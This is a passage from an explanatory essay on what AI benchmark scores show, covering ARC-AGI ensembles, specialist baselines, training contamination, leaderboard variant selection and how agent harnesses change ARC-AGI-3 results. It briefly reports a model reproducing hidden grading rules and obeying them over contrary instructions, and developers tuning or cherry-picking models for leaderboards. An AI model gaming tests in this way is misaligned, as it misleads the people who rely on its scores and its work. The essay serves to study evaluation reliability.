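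Nguyen and Trinh's best result, 56.67%, came from a larger model with 125 billion parameters, divided into many sub-networks called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. The model left too little memory for working on many puzzles at once, so they cut the number of experts per layer from 512 to 296. They chose which to keep partly by which ones the model used on ARC training tasks, and kept those needed for writing programs. The deleted experts may have mattered for other kinds of work, and an ARC score would not reflect that loss. The 56.67% therefore understates the original model's ability on ARC, because the contest limits held it back, and may overstate its ability on other tasks.

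Fields Model therefore seems more likely than not to contain a general model, since the score jumped so far in a year when good open-weight models became available. But 91.25% is far above 56.67%, so Chen must have done something that Nguyen and Trinh did not.

The news reports also don't establish whether Chen's second-place entry on ARC-AGI-3 used the same system. Tufa Labs won that contest with 72.56% and came second on ARC-AGI-2. With thousands of teams entering, it is very unlikely that the same two competitors took the top two places in both contests by luck. Something carried over, but it could have been their skill, their tools or a shared open-weight model. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs' entry halfway through the ARC-AGI-3 contest was a small open-source language model that played the games by writing and running Python. Such a model could also be used on grid puzzles with a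 different harness.

### Why ensembles score well

Suppose a developer has ten solvers, and each solves 10% of the puzzles. The share that at least one of them solves is the ensemble's *coverage*. If all ten succeed on the same puzzles, coverage is 10%. If no two succeed on the same puzzle, it is 100%. If their successes are independent, each puzzle has a 0.9¹⁰ chance of defeating all ten, which is about 35%, so coverage is 65%. In general, for independent solvers with success rates *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

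*coverage* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

Coverage is only an upper limit on the score, because the ensemble still has to choose which answers to submit. With two attempts and no way to tell which solver is right, it could submit the answers of two randomly chosen solvers. It could also look for an answer that two solvers share. Such an answer is probably right, because there are so many ways to fill in a grid wrongly that two independent solvers will seldom make exactly the same mistake. The table assumes that wrong answers never match and that the ensemble submits any shared answer first.

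| How the ten solvers' successes overlap | Coverage | Score with two random picks | Score when agreement comes first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| They coincide | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| They are independent | 65% | 19% | 34% |
| They never overlap | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The solvers that never overlap have perfect coverage but score lower than the independent ones, because no two of them agree on the right answer. An ensemble benefits from different solvers only if it can tell when each is right.

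ARC's demonstration pairs provide a way to check candidate programs. A solver that writes programs can run them on the demonstrations and discard any that get one wrong. If this check were perfect, the ten solvers that never overlap would score 100%, because only the correct program for each puzzle would remain. In practice some wrong programs pass, as "the outline farthest from the lone cell" might in the invented puzzle. A neural network that writes grids directly produces no program to check, so NVARC compares its candidates across rotated and recoloured views instead.

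The second attempt lets a solver use both a direct answer and a program's output. In Nguyen and Trinh's system, the reasoning model first gives an answer, then writes a Python program for the same puzzle. If the program reproduces every demonstration, its output becomes a candidate for the second attempt. They found that these second answers, when available, were usually right.

Real solvers solve many of the same tasks. In the 2024 contest on ARC-AGI-1, the top prize-winning entry scored 53.5%, while all the entries together covered 81% of the hidden tasks. AlexNot and NVARC are very different solvers, but combining them seems to have helped less than their headline scores suggest. Their combined 31.53% on the semi-private tasks is 7.5 points above NVARC's winning score on the private ones. But NVARC's developers reported 27.64% on hidden tasks in 2025, and Nguyen and Trinh's four runs of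 the released model averaged 28.96% on the semi-private set. The real gain was therefore probably between 2.5 and 4 points, though even that is uncertain because repeated runs of the same NVARC setup had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. If the two solvers' successes were independent and AlexNot's 13.33% carried over to hidden tasks, together they would cover about 38%.

### A mathematics contest

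Teams also enter ensembles and specialized models in contests other than ARC. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize (AIMO 2), a Kaggle contest that ended in 2025, tested entries on 50 hidden olympiad problems with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. An NVIDIA team won by solving 34 of them with an open-weight model it had fine-tuned on mathematics.

The organizers later compared the entries with a preview of OpenAI's o3, a general model, on the 50 problems used for the contest's running leaderboard. The best entries had solved about two thirds of these problems. o3 solved 47 at its highest computing setting. The entries from more than 2,000 teams also solved 47 when combined, counting a problem as solved if at least one team had solved it.

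These two scores of 47 are very different achievements. No team could have submitted the combined result, because picking the right entry for each problem would have required knowing the answers. With so many teams, luck also matters. If 2,000 teams had each guessed a number at random, at least one would have been right on about 86% of the problems, since 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ is 0.86. Most teams did better than guessing, but when only one or two solved a hard problem, their correct answers might well have been flukes. Random guessing could not solve so many problems on ARC, where each answer is a whole grid.

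The preview of o3, by contrast, had to choose its own answers. Its score of 47 is fairly good evidence of wide mathematical ability, because it shows that in 2025 a general model could solve many more of these problems than any single entry built for the contest. The comparison doesn't show that a general model was better value for money, since o3 used far more computing power than Kaggle allowed.

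### The specialist baseline

The *specialist baseline* for a benchmark is the best known score from a system built only for that benchmark. A score well above it is harder to explain by specialization alone.

Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes this more precise:

*odds after the score* = *odds before* × *P*(score | general) / *P*(score | specialized).

Suppose somebody tests a system without knowing whether it is general or specialized. A general system has a 90% chance of scoring at least as high as this one did, and a specialized system has a 5% chance, so such a score is 18 times as likely if the system is general. If the two kinds seemed equally likely before the test, the probability that the system is general rises from 50% to about 95%. If only one such system in ten is general, it rises from 10% to 67%.

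Then suppose specialized systems improve until they also have a 0.9 probability of scoring that high. The ratio falls to 1, and the score no longer changes the odds. A high score is no longer evidence that a system can do anything else, although the benchmark still measures skill at its own tasks and the general system is as general as before.

At the end of 2025, Anthropic's general model Claude Opus 4.5 held the highest verified ARC-AGI-2 score among commercial models, 37.6% at $2.20 a task, according to ARC Prize. The specialist baseline was NVARC's 24%. By December 2026, that baseline had risen to Fields Model's 91.25%, and the general model Argon's 91.3% was not meaningfully higher. The evidence that Argon is a general model comes from its training and its results elsewhere, rather than from this score.

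Fields Model is an awkward baseline if it has a general model inside, because that model might do many other things. A stricter baseline would include only systems that cannot do much else, because they are too small or have never been trained on anything but ARC. The table gives ARC-AGI-2 scores for several specialized systems.

| System | What it is built from | Score | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
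| TRM | A network of 7 million parameters, trained on ARC from scratch | 7.8% | Public evaluation |
| AlexNot | Program search, with no neural network | 13.33% | Public evaluation |
| Unnamed model, 2026 | A network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch | 35.69% | Kaggle leaderboard |
| NVARC | Mainly an open-weight language model cut down to grid symbols | 24.03% | Private |
| Nguyen and Trinh's best system | An open-weight reasoning model with many parts removed | 56.67% | Semi-private |
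| Fields Model | Not described in news reports | 91.25% | Private |

According to ARC Prize, TRM scores about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, even though it contains no language or knowledge of the world. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* reports a similar score from a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card, using the public puzzles with their test answers hidden. Vakde chose ARC partly because every concept needed in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. A score in the mid-40s on ARC-AGI-1 is therefore very little evidence of ability outside such puzzles.

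Faisal reports that the 76-million-parameter model moved the stricter baseline for ARC-AGI-2 to 35.69%, about two points below the 37.6% that had put Opus 4.5 at the top of the commercial models a year earlier. In 2025, someone could reasonably have taken 37.6% as a sign of broad reasoning ability. It would be much weaker evidence now, because a network thousands of times smaller than a typical commercial model comes close to that score.

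Building even a tiny model may require a general one. If the tiny model's training puzzles came from a large language model, as most of NVARC's did, some of the larger model's ability to invent and explain rules has gone into the data. The tiny model still belongs in the stricter baseline because it can only solve puzzles.

A baseline may also be low because few people have tried to raise it. If nobody has tried to beat a benchmark with a specialized system, the 0.05 in the example would be a guess. A low baseline is more informative on ARC, because its contests offer large prizes and attract thousands of teams, though Kaggle's limits on computing power may keep that baseline below what a specialist with a bigger budget could reach.

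Specialists can also weaken a general model's score as evidence without matching it exactly. If they had a 0.3 probability of reaching the score in the example, the ratio would fall from 18 to 3.

### How contests separate the kinds

Some contests for SAT and SMT solvers treat combinations of existing solvers as a separate kind of entry. A SAT solver determines whether any choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true, and an SMT solver does the same for formulas that also involve things like arithmetic. Different solvers are fast on different formulas, so a *portfolio* of several solvers can outperform any one of them. In 2007 the portfolio SATzilla, which predicts from a formula's features which solver will finish fastest, won several medals at the international SAT competition.

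When a solver finds values that make a formula true, a computer can check them almost instantly, so a portfolio can run all its solvers and take the first answer that works. This makes it especially easy to raise a portfolio's score by adding solvers that handle different problems. Organizers worried that people who submitted portfolios would get credit for other people's solvers. The SAT competition has since barred portfolios of different groups' solvers from its main track. The SMT competition's rules have required anyone who submits a program that calls other people's solvers to name them and explain what the new program adds. These rules concern credit and progress on solving methods rather than generality, but they also make the results easier to interpret, because a win in the SAT competition's main track is evidence about a single method.

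ARC Prize allows ensembles but distinguishes them from general models. Its leaderboard has a category for Kaggle systems, and its largest prize for ARC-AGI-2 in 2026 depended on more than the score. Under ARC Prize's rules, the $275,000 Grand Prize went to the best write-up of a solution. Judges rated each write-up from 0 to 5 on six criteria and averaged the ratings. In the 2025 contest, the criteria for papers included accuracy and "universality", meaning whether the approach would work beyond ARC.

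Chen won the 2026 Grand Prize, so the judges must have thought well of both the approach and the score. If universality was still among the criteria, the prize is some evidence that the method is not just a collection of tricks for coloured grids. The evidence isn't strong, since an account with zero for universality and full marks on the other five criteria would still average 4.2 out of 5.

### A general method in a specialized solver

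Under the specialist baseline, a solver built for ARC counts as evidence that ARC doesn't require wide ability. A defender of such solvers could reply that a solver's method may be general even if the finished program is not. Searching for short programs that explain the data is a reasonable approach to many problems, and trying it first on ARC doesn't show that it works only there.

Case and Danger make this argument for AlexNot. Their second version, AlexNot-ODE, looks for differential equations, which describe how a quantity changes over time, such as how fast a cup of coffee cools. It recovered known equations from physics, the life sciences and business using sparse and noisy measurements. Both versions look for a short description that fits the data, and few ARC solvers have succeeded on a task so different from coloured grids.

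This is evidence that the method is general, but weaker evidence that the solver that ran on Kaggle is general. Operations for moving and filling shapes are no use on a series of temperatures, so people had to give the second version different operations, or in Chollet's terms, new priors for a new domain. Case and Danger also knew in advance which equations they hoped to recover, and could have chosen operations that made those equations easy to find. Data from a process that nobody had yet described would be a harder test.

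Almost any specialized system contains some method that works on other tasks. Deep Blue searched through possible moves and countermoves, which works for many board games, but Deep Blue itself could not play them. It is more useful to compare how much work people must do to adapt a method to a new kind of task. For AlexNot, they may need to write new operations and pattern-matchers. For NVARC, they would need to produce something like another hundred thousand practice puzzles, and possibly restore the vocabulary that its developers removed from the model.

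## General models that have been prepared for the test

NVARC is clearly a specialist, since it trained on a hundred thousand practice puzzles. A general model may also have trained on ARC puzzles, either because its developer wanted a good score or because its training data came from the internet, where the public puzzles are posted. General models and specialized systems therefore differ partly in degree. The meaning of a general model's score depends on which of four things its training included.

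| Training included | A high score is still evidence that the model can |
| --- | --- |
| The test items themselves | Recall those items, and perhaps little else |
| Tasks that the benchmark's makers published for practice | Solve new tasks of the same kind after practice |
| Synthetic tasks made in the style of the test | Solve new tasks that resemble the imitations |
| Reinforcement learning on a wide class of tasks that happens to include the benchmark | Solve many kinds of task in that class |

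In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

"Contamination" usually means that test items got into the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) use the word more broadly in *Benchmark Contamination*, to mean any answer-related information that lets a system reach a score without the ability the score is supposed to show. They point out that keeping the test private, as ARC Prize does, stops the items from leaking but doesn't prevent the other kinds of preparation.

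### Leaked test items

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. A model gets the description and the code, and its fix has to pass hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI, which created the set, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for details of each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

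Many of the tests were also faulty, which makes a leak more useful to a model. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a function with a particular name that the description never mentions, so passing them is better evidence of earlier exposure to the material than of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added the parameter the tests required.

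*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an experiment on how much leaked benchmarks can raise a model's scores. Researchers trained one copy of a small model on 15,000 clean examples, and it averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. A second copy trained on 10,000 clean examples plus the full contents of all six benchmarks, repeated three times, and averaged 53.3%. A third trained on 1.2 million clean examples and averaged 61.2%. The leak raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half the 18.7-point gain from using 80 times as much clean data. Still, the second copy solved only 40% of the problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, even though it had trained on them three times.

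Recall also does not prove that a model would have failed otherwise. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four models some solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same test, in order, with the answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and copied a typo from it. Marking every recited item as wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four.

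That adjusted score is a lower limit. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100% to 3.7%, but it solved every problem it had not recited, though there were only six. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, its score fell from 91% to 17%, but the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the recited problems and 86% of the rest. It may have trained on the rest too, without reciting them. But the gap between those two rates is much smaller than the fall in its score, so the change in the ranking may exaggerate how far ERNIE is behind.

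### o3 and the public puzzles

In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5% that year. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called the result a genuine breakthrough, but noted that OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public training set, or 300 puzzles. This broke no rules, because ARC Prize publishes those puzzles for training. An OpenAI employee said that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training and that the company did no extra tuning for ARC.

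The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was impressed by o3 but uneasy about its training on ARC puzzles. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024), she wrote that ARC had appealed to her partly because a solver should not need any such training, and she wondered whether o3 could do as well without it. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without the training.

The best available evidence of how much practice helped came in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of o3 that it said it had not directly trained on ARC. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that this version scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 at its medium reasoning setting, more than 20 points below the earlier version, which had trained on 300 practice puzzles. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of that gap was due to practice, because the two versions differed in other ways. The released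 model was smaller, as The Decoder reported, it had less computing power for each puzzle, and OpenAI had tuned it for chat. It also returned no answer to seven of the 100 puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong.

The 53% is still about ten times GPT-4o's score, so most of o3's improvement over GPT-4o probably didn't depend on direct training on ARC. But the released model's training data may have included some public puzzles from the internet, and the model scored under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

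### Imitations of the test

Developers who run out of public tasks can make more, as NVARC's did. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied an extreme form of this, in which a training item has the same content as a test item but different wording. They trained models on such duplicates, and scores rose even on test items that had no duplicate in the training data, but not on related benchmarks. Training on items that were merely similar by a standard measure produced no such gain.

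This is a problem for anyone who relies on hidden test items, because a better score on unseen items normally suggests that a model has learned something general. These models had learned more than the individual items, but what they learned seems to have helped only on that benchmark.

### The colour code

In late 2025, ARC Prize found signs that another general model, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, had been trained on ARC data. ARC Prize's test software presents each grid as rows of digits, and the prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. The model's reasoning referred to 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", which are the colours ARC uses for those digits, though nothing about the digits themselves suggests those colours.

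Chollet and colleagues conclude that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. They describe a problem they call knowledge overfitting, in which a reasoning model that has learned from the public puzzles can do well on the private ones without having memorized them, if the two sets are similar enough. They believe this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but they don't know whether it is deliberate or how much it raises scores.

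The colour code is strong evidence of exposure, but it gives little indication of how much. A model could learn the code from a few web pages, from the source code of a program that displays the puzzles, or by practising on thousands of puzzles.

That practice might even have been part of much broader training. According to Chollet and colleagues, reasoning models do reliably well in domains where they have enough background knowledge and their answers can be checked. Mathematics, programming contests and ARC puzzles meet both conditions, so a developer could use reinforcement learning on all of them together. If the developer gave ARC about as much attention as the other domains, the ARC score fairly represents the model's ability across them. If ARC got far more attention, perhaps because the score would appear in the launch announcement, the model is closer to Fields Model in this respect.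 Four major AI companies reported ARC scores in 2025, so developers have an incentive to favor ARC. Outsiders usually can't tell how a developer divided the training, and the same doubt applies to Argon's 91.3%.

### Choosing the best of many variants

Developers can also prepare by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents this on Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta privately tested 27 variants there before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but one of their experiments doesn't depend on Meta's motives. They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models scoring in between.

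Each of those scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If 27 equally good variants had errors of that size, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average, purely by luck. If the variants really differ in quality, picking the highest score can raise the result even more.

Meta also submitted a different model to the leaderboard from the one it released to the public. LMArena said that Meta had customized the submitted model to appeal to human voters, and The Decoder (2025) described its answers as longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. The ordinary version later ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* (2025). The customized model's result was real, but users could infer little from that score about the model they could download.

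Singh and colleagues also tested the effect of training on Arena conversations. When these made up 70% of a small model's fine-tuning data instead of none, its win rate against a rival model on separate Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. They think this suggests that the gains are highly specific. That may be right, but practice at conversation probably wouldn't teach a model many facts, so a different test of conversation would have been a better check.

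### Fresh questions

One way to detect training on test items is to write new items that match the old ones and see whether the score falls. The best-known example is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 arithmetic problems modelled on GSM8K and described in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024). People wrote the problems without help from AI, aiming for the same number of steps and similar-sized answers.

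A lower score would mean little if the new problems were harder, so the researchers checked this in three ways:

- Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones.
- Two older models, trained only on data from before GSM8K was published, did about equally well on both sets.

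Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse fairly consistently. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have kept the test out of only that model's training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that strong models had learned to do the arithmetic whether or not they had seen the test.

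The size of the set matters too. At 80% accuracy, the difference between scores on two sets of about 1,200 problems has a standard error of 1.6 points, so an 8-point drop is hard to attribute to chance. With two sets of 120 ARC puzzles and a score near 91%, a 7-point drop would be of borderline statistical significance.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares current models' scores on 89 programming tasks with their scores on altered versions from a benchmark called MaxxBench. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are bigger than any in the GSM1k study, but harder to interpret. The alterations changed the requirements or the starting code, which could have made some tasks harder for anyone, and the comparison includes no checks of human difficulty like those for GSM1k.

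Showing that a model is narrow requires tests that change the task itself. New questions in the same format, even perfectly matched ones, can only reveal overfitting to particular items. Fields Model has already passed a test of this kind by scoring 91.25% on puzzles it had never seen, but it may still be unable to do anything else.

METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, had software project maintainers review AI-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. The maintainers would have rejected many of the fixes. New problems with the same kind of automatic marking would not have exposed this. METR doesn't consider the result a fundamental limit on the models' abilities, since better prompting or human feedback might make more of the fixes acceptable.

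### When practice is just learning

Developers could reply that targeted training is how anyone gets good at something. People practise for driving tests, and we don't say they can't really drive. Angulo and colleagues partly agree, since they don't count earlier exposure as contamination unless it lets the system succeed without using the ability in question.

The reply holds when the practised skill is the one the user cares about. A company that wants its Python bugs fixed should want a model that has practised on thousands of them. Even an overfitted model may be useful. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size.

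Practicing for a test doesn't make a model better at its job when the practice teaches something that only the test rewards. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro's output included hidden marking rules on 9 of 63 programming tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In an earlier study by Schaeffer and Räuker, the model kept following such rules even after the researchers changed the instructions to contradict them. A user would want the model to follow the new instructions, so in those cases the practice had made it worse at the job.

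The reply is also weak for ARC, because hardly anyone needs coloured grids filled in. People care about the score mainly as a sign of how well a system handles problems it hasn't prepared for, and practising for the test makes the score weaker evidence of that.

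## How much of a score comes from the model, the harness and the developer

Practice changes a model before a test, but the software around the model (the harness) can also change its score during the test, even if the model stays the same. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. Its best score was 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. Both scores are correct because they are for different systems that contain the same model.

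### Where the system ends

A score depends on the model, the harness, the computing budget and the people who tuned them. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (*M*, *H*) of model and harness, and treats the pair as what a test measures. The *system boundary* separates what counts as the tested system from what counts as outside help.

Whether to count the harness's contribution to a score depends on what someone wants to know. A customer who plans to run a model inside a particular harness should count both. Someone who wants to know what the model could do in other software has to ask how much the harness contributed. Memory of earlier moves is useful in most jobs, but a hint about how grid games usually work is closer to giving the model some of the answers.

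The people who tuned the system are absent during the test, so they can affect the score only through the harness and the training. Lehmann and Vahdati point out that if an engineer must redesign the harness for every new task, what improves is "the engineer's understanding, transferred into the system by hand". Chollet had the same worry when he counted the developer as part of the system.

### Two harnesses for one model

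ARC-AGI-3 rewards efficient play. According to the benchmark's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the score for a completed level is roughly

(*h*/*a*)²,

where *a* is the number of actions the agent took and *h* is the number a fairly good human player took on a first attempt. An agent that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 gets 1%. Unfinished levels earn nothing, and later levels count for more. Forgetting is therefore expensive, because the agent wastes actions relearning the rules and may never reach the levels that matter most.

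*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) compares two harnesses that send the game to the model as text and ask for a move. The standard harness includes the model's earlier visible replies but not its private reasoning, and drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. Its prompt says the model can write down information to carry forward. The provider adapter also returns the private reasoning, and it replaces old turns with a summary, which developers call compaction.

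ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

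More reasoning usually made the runs cheaper because Astra finished the games in fewer moves. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Astra with the adapter scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to none.

### Why the credit has no single division

The table includes several *ablations*, which change one part of a system and hold the rest fixed to measure the effect on the score. Switching from the standard harness to the adapter adds 35.9 points at maximum effort and 59.8 at medium effort. Raising the effort from medium to maximum adds 24.1 points with the standard harness and 0.2 with the adapter.

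Suppose someone makes both changes, going from medium effort with the standard harness (38.6%) to maximum effort with the adapter (98.6%). Of the 60 points gained, the harness gets credit for 59.8 if it changes first and 35.9 if it changes second. The difference between those two figures is the size of the *interaction*:

*interaction* = *score*(both changes) − *score*(adapter only) − *score*(effort only) + *score*(neither)

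= 98.6 − 98.4 − 62.7 + 38.6 = −23.9.

The order matters whenever the interaction isn't zero. Here it is negative, because extra thinking partly makes up for lost memory and because the adapter leaves hardly any points to gain. One convention, the Shapley value from game theory, averages over both orders and credits the harness with about 48 points and the extra effort with about 12. That is a reasonable way to divide credit, but a customer who already uses the adapter would gain only 0.2 points from the extra effort.

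The interaction between a model and its harness is even stronger. A model and the software that submits its moves each score zero without the other, so one could attribute the whole score to either.

For this reason, Constantin's title goes too far in saying that Astra's score came "not" from the model. In July, OpenAI gave an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same two kinds of memory, and it scored 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. If the harness alone could produce 99.9%, Sol would have scored that too. Constantin is right about the comparison many outlets repeated, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, because the first score used the adapter and the second used the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, which is still a big difference between the models.

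### Lost memories

OpenAI investigated Sol's low scores because they seemed odd for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes them to two features of the standard harness. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again. It also dropped old moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much text.

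Noqta's *ARC-AGI-3 2026* (2026) credits the harness with a larger, fivefold improvement, from 7.8% to 38.3%. But the 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, while the 38.3% comes from the public ones. On the public games alone, the improvement was a little under threefold.

A few months earlier, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had found that the two models could tell what an action did in one place but failed to turn this into a general rule. OpenAI's result suggests that some of those failures were failures of memory, since it is hard to build a rule from observations whose meaning a model keeps forgetting. Memory can't explain all of them, because Sol was still far from a perfect score after OpenAI had restored its memory.

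OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings. Lencevicius tried to separate their effects, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games. Each row of this table has one intended difference from the row above it.

| Configuration | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning returned | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harness | Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
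| Summaries and notes | Summarized | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summaries only | Summarized | No | No | 36.3 |
| Provider adapter | Summarized | No | Yes | 71.8 |

The gap is 62.6 points. Summarizing old turns closes 86% of it, removing the invitation to take notes reopens 43%, and returning the private reasoning closes the remaining 57%. The second configuration gets within nine points of the adapter without private reasoning, so the 57% doesn't measure what private reasoning is worth by itself. Notes and retained reasoning may be partial substitutes, since either can preserve a useful discovery. Lencevicius did not run a configuration with both, so the shares for a different order of steps are unknown.

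The figures are also uncertain because each score counts only one run per game. In the third configuration, one game's run ended early because of a limit on summary length, and Lencevicius replaced it after changing the limit. If the original run counted instead, the share attributed to private reasoning would fall from 57% to 35%. Two runs of the standard harness on the same game scored 58 and 18.

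Lencevicius has firmer evidence from a simpler, artificial task, in which a model sees a fact and needs it many steps later, after the harness has dropped it. When a small OpenAI model could look the fact up again, it succeeded in all 200 episodes. When it couldn't, it succeeded in 15, or 7.5%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A model from Anthropic succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up and in none when it couldn't. Dropping old turns therefore does the most damage when the agent can't recover what it knew. Losing a rule that took fifty moves to discover in a game is also harmful, because the agent can recover it only by making more moves.

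### Memory and knowledge of the games

A harness's memory would also help with programming or research, but its advice about ARC games probably wouldn't. The technical report describes two ways in which a harness containing such advice can inflate a score.

*Task-specific overfitting* comes from knowledge of particular games. To show how extreme this can be, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on every public game by replaying a person's moves. *Domain-specific overfitting* comes from preparing for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for instance by training on imitations of them or writing strategies into the harness.

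ARC Prize also tested how well harnesses carry over from one game to another. It hired researchers to build general harnesses with three games in mind, then ran them on the rest of the public games, which the researchers hadn't had access to. A team at Duke University built a harness that let the model write Python code to search its own history. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

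The two results suggest that a harness's score on one game is a poor guide to its score on the next. ARC Prize concluded that success on seen games does not translate to unseen ones, but Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness on TR87, which was not among the three games the researchers had targeted. That score also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and choose good moves, which was not clear from its 0%.

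Sol's scores on the 25 public games give a rough idea of how much each kind of help can add. The third harness is Schema, which Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

| Harness around GPT-5.6 Sol | What it supplies | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Visible history and notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Retained reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
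| Schema | A procedure for modelling each game as a program | 95.35% |

Schema has the model write the rules of a game as an executable program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. This method can be used to investigate anything, and Zeng and colleagues compare it to physics. But they designed Schema for these games and could study the public ones. They also reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger setup and kept the higher score. The 57-point difference between the last two rows therefore reflects a general method, knowledge of the format, and reruns of low-scoring games.

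General tools were not enough for the models of early 2026 to score well on the games. In May, ARC Prize adapted OpenClaw, a general agent harness, to the games and let it use memory and run code. It scored 5.2% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

More specialized help can also make a system worse. Tufa Labs led the ARC-AGI-3 contest at its halfway point with a light harness, and according to ARC Prize, the team found that hand-crafted tools hurt the model's performance. The third-placed entrant had built a mechanism to generate several candidate moves and choose between them, but got its best score with all the extra machinery turned off. NVIDIA left out an ARC-specific layer for modelling the games because it wanted to test a general agent. It still borrowed parts of the interface from VISTA, a harness that other researchers had built for ARC-AGI-3,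 so its system had some help from people who knew the games.

Lehmann and Vahdati measured how much of a harness's improvement carries over to other games. They had models write their own ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and revise them twice, using feedback from five games, then tested every version on those five and on twenty others. Across 27 independent attempts, the first versions scored about the same on both groups, 26.1 on the five and 24.5 on the twenty. The revisions added 8.4 points on the five games but only a third as much on the twenty, 2.8 points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 7.4.

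By contrast, harnesses that people steered have reached 100 on the public games with Sol and with Anthropic's Opus 5. People may be better at this kind of engineering. But the harnesses' developers could study all 25 public games, so some of that score might also disappear on new ones.

### Equal scores in December 2025

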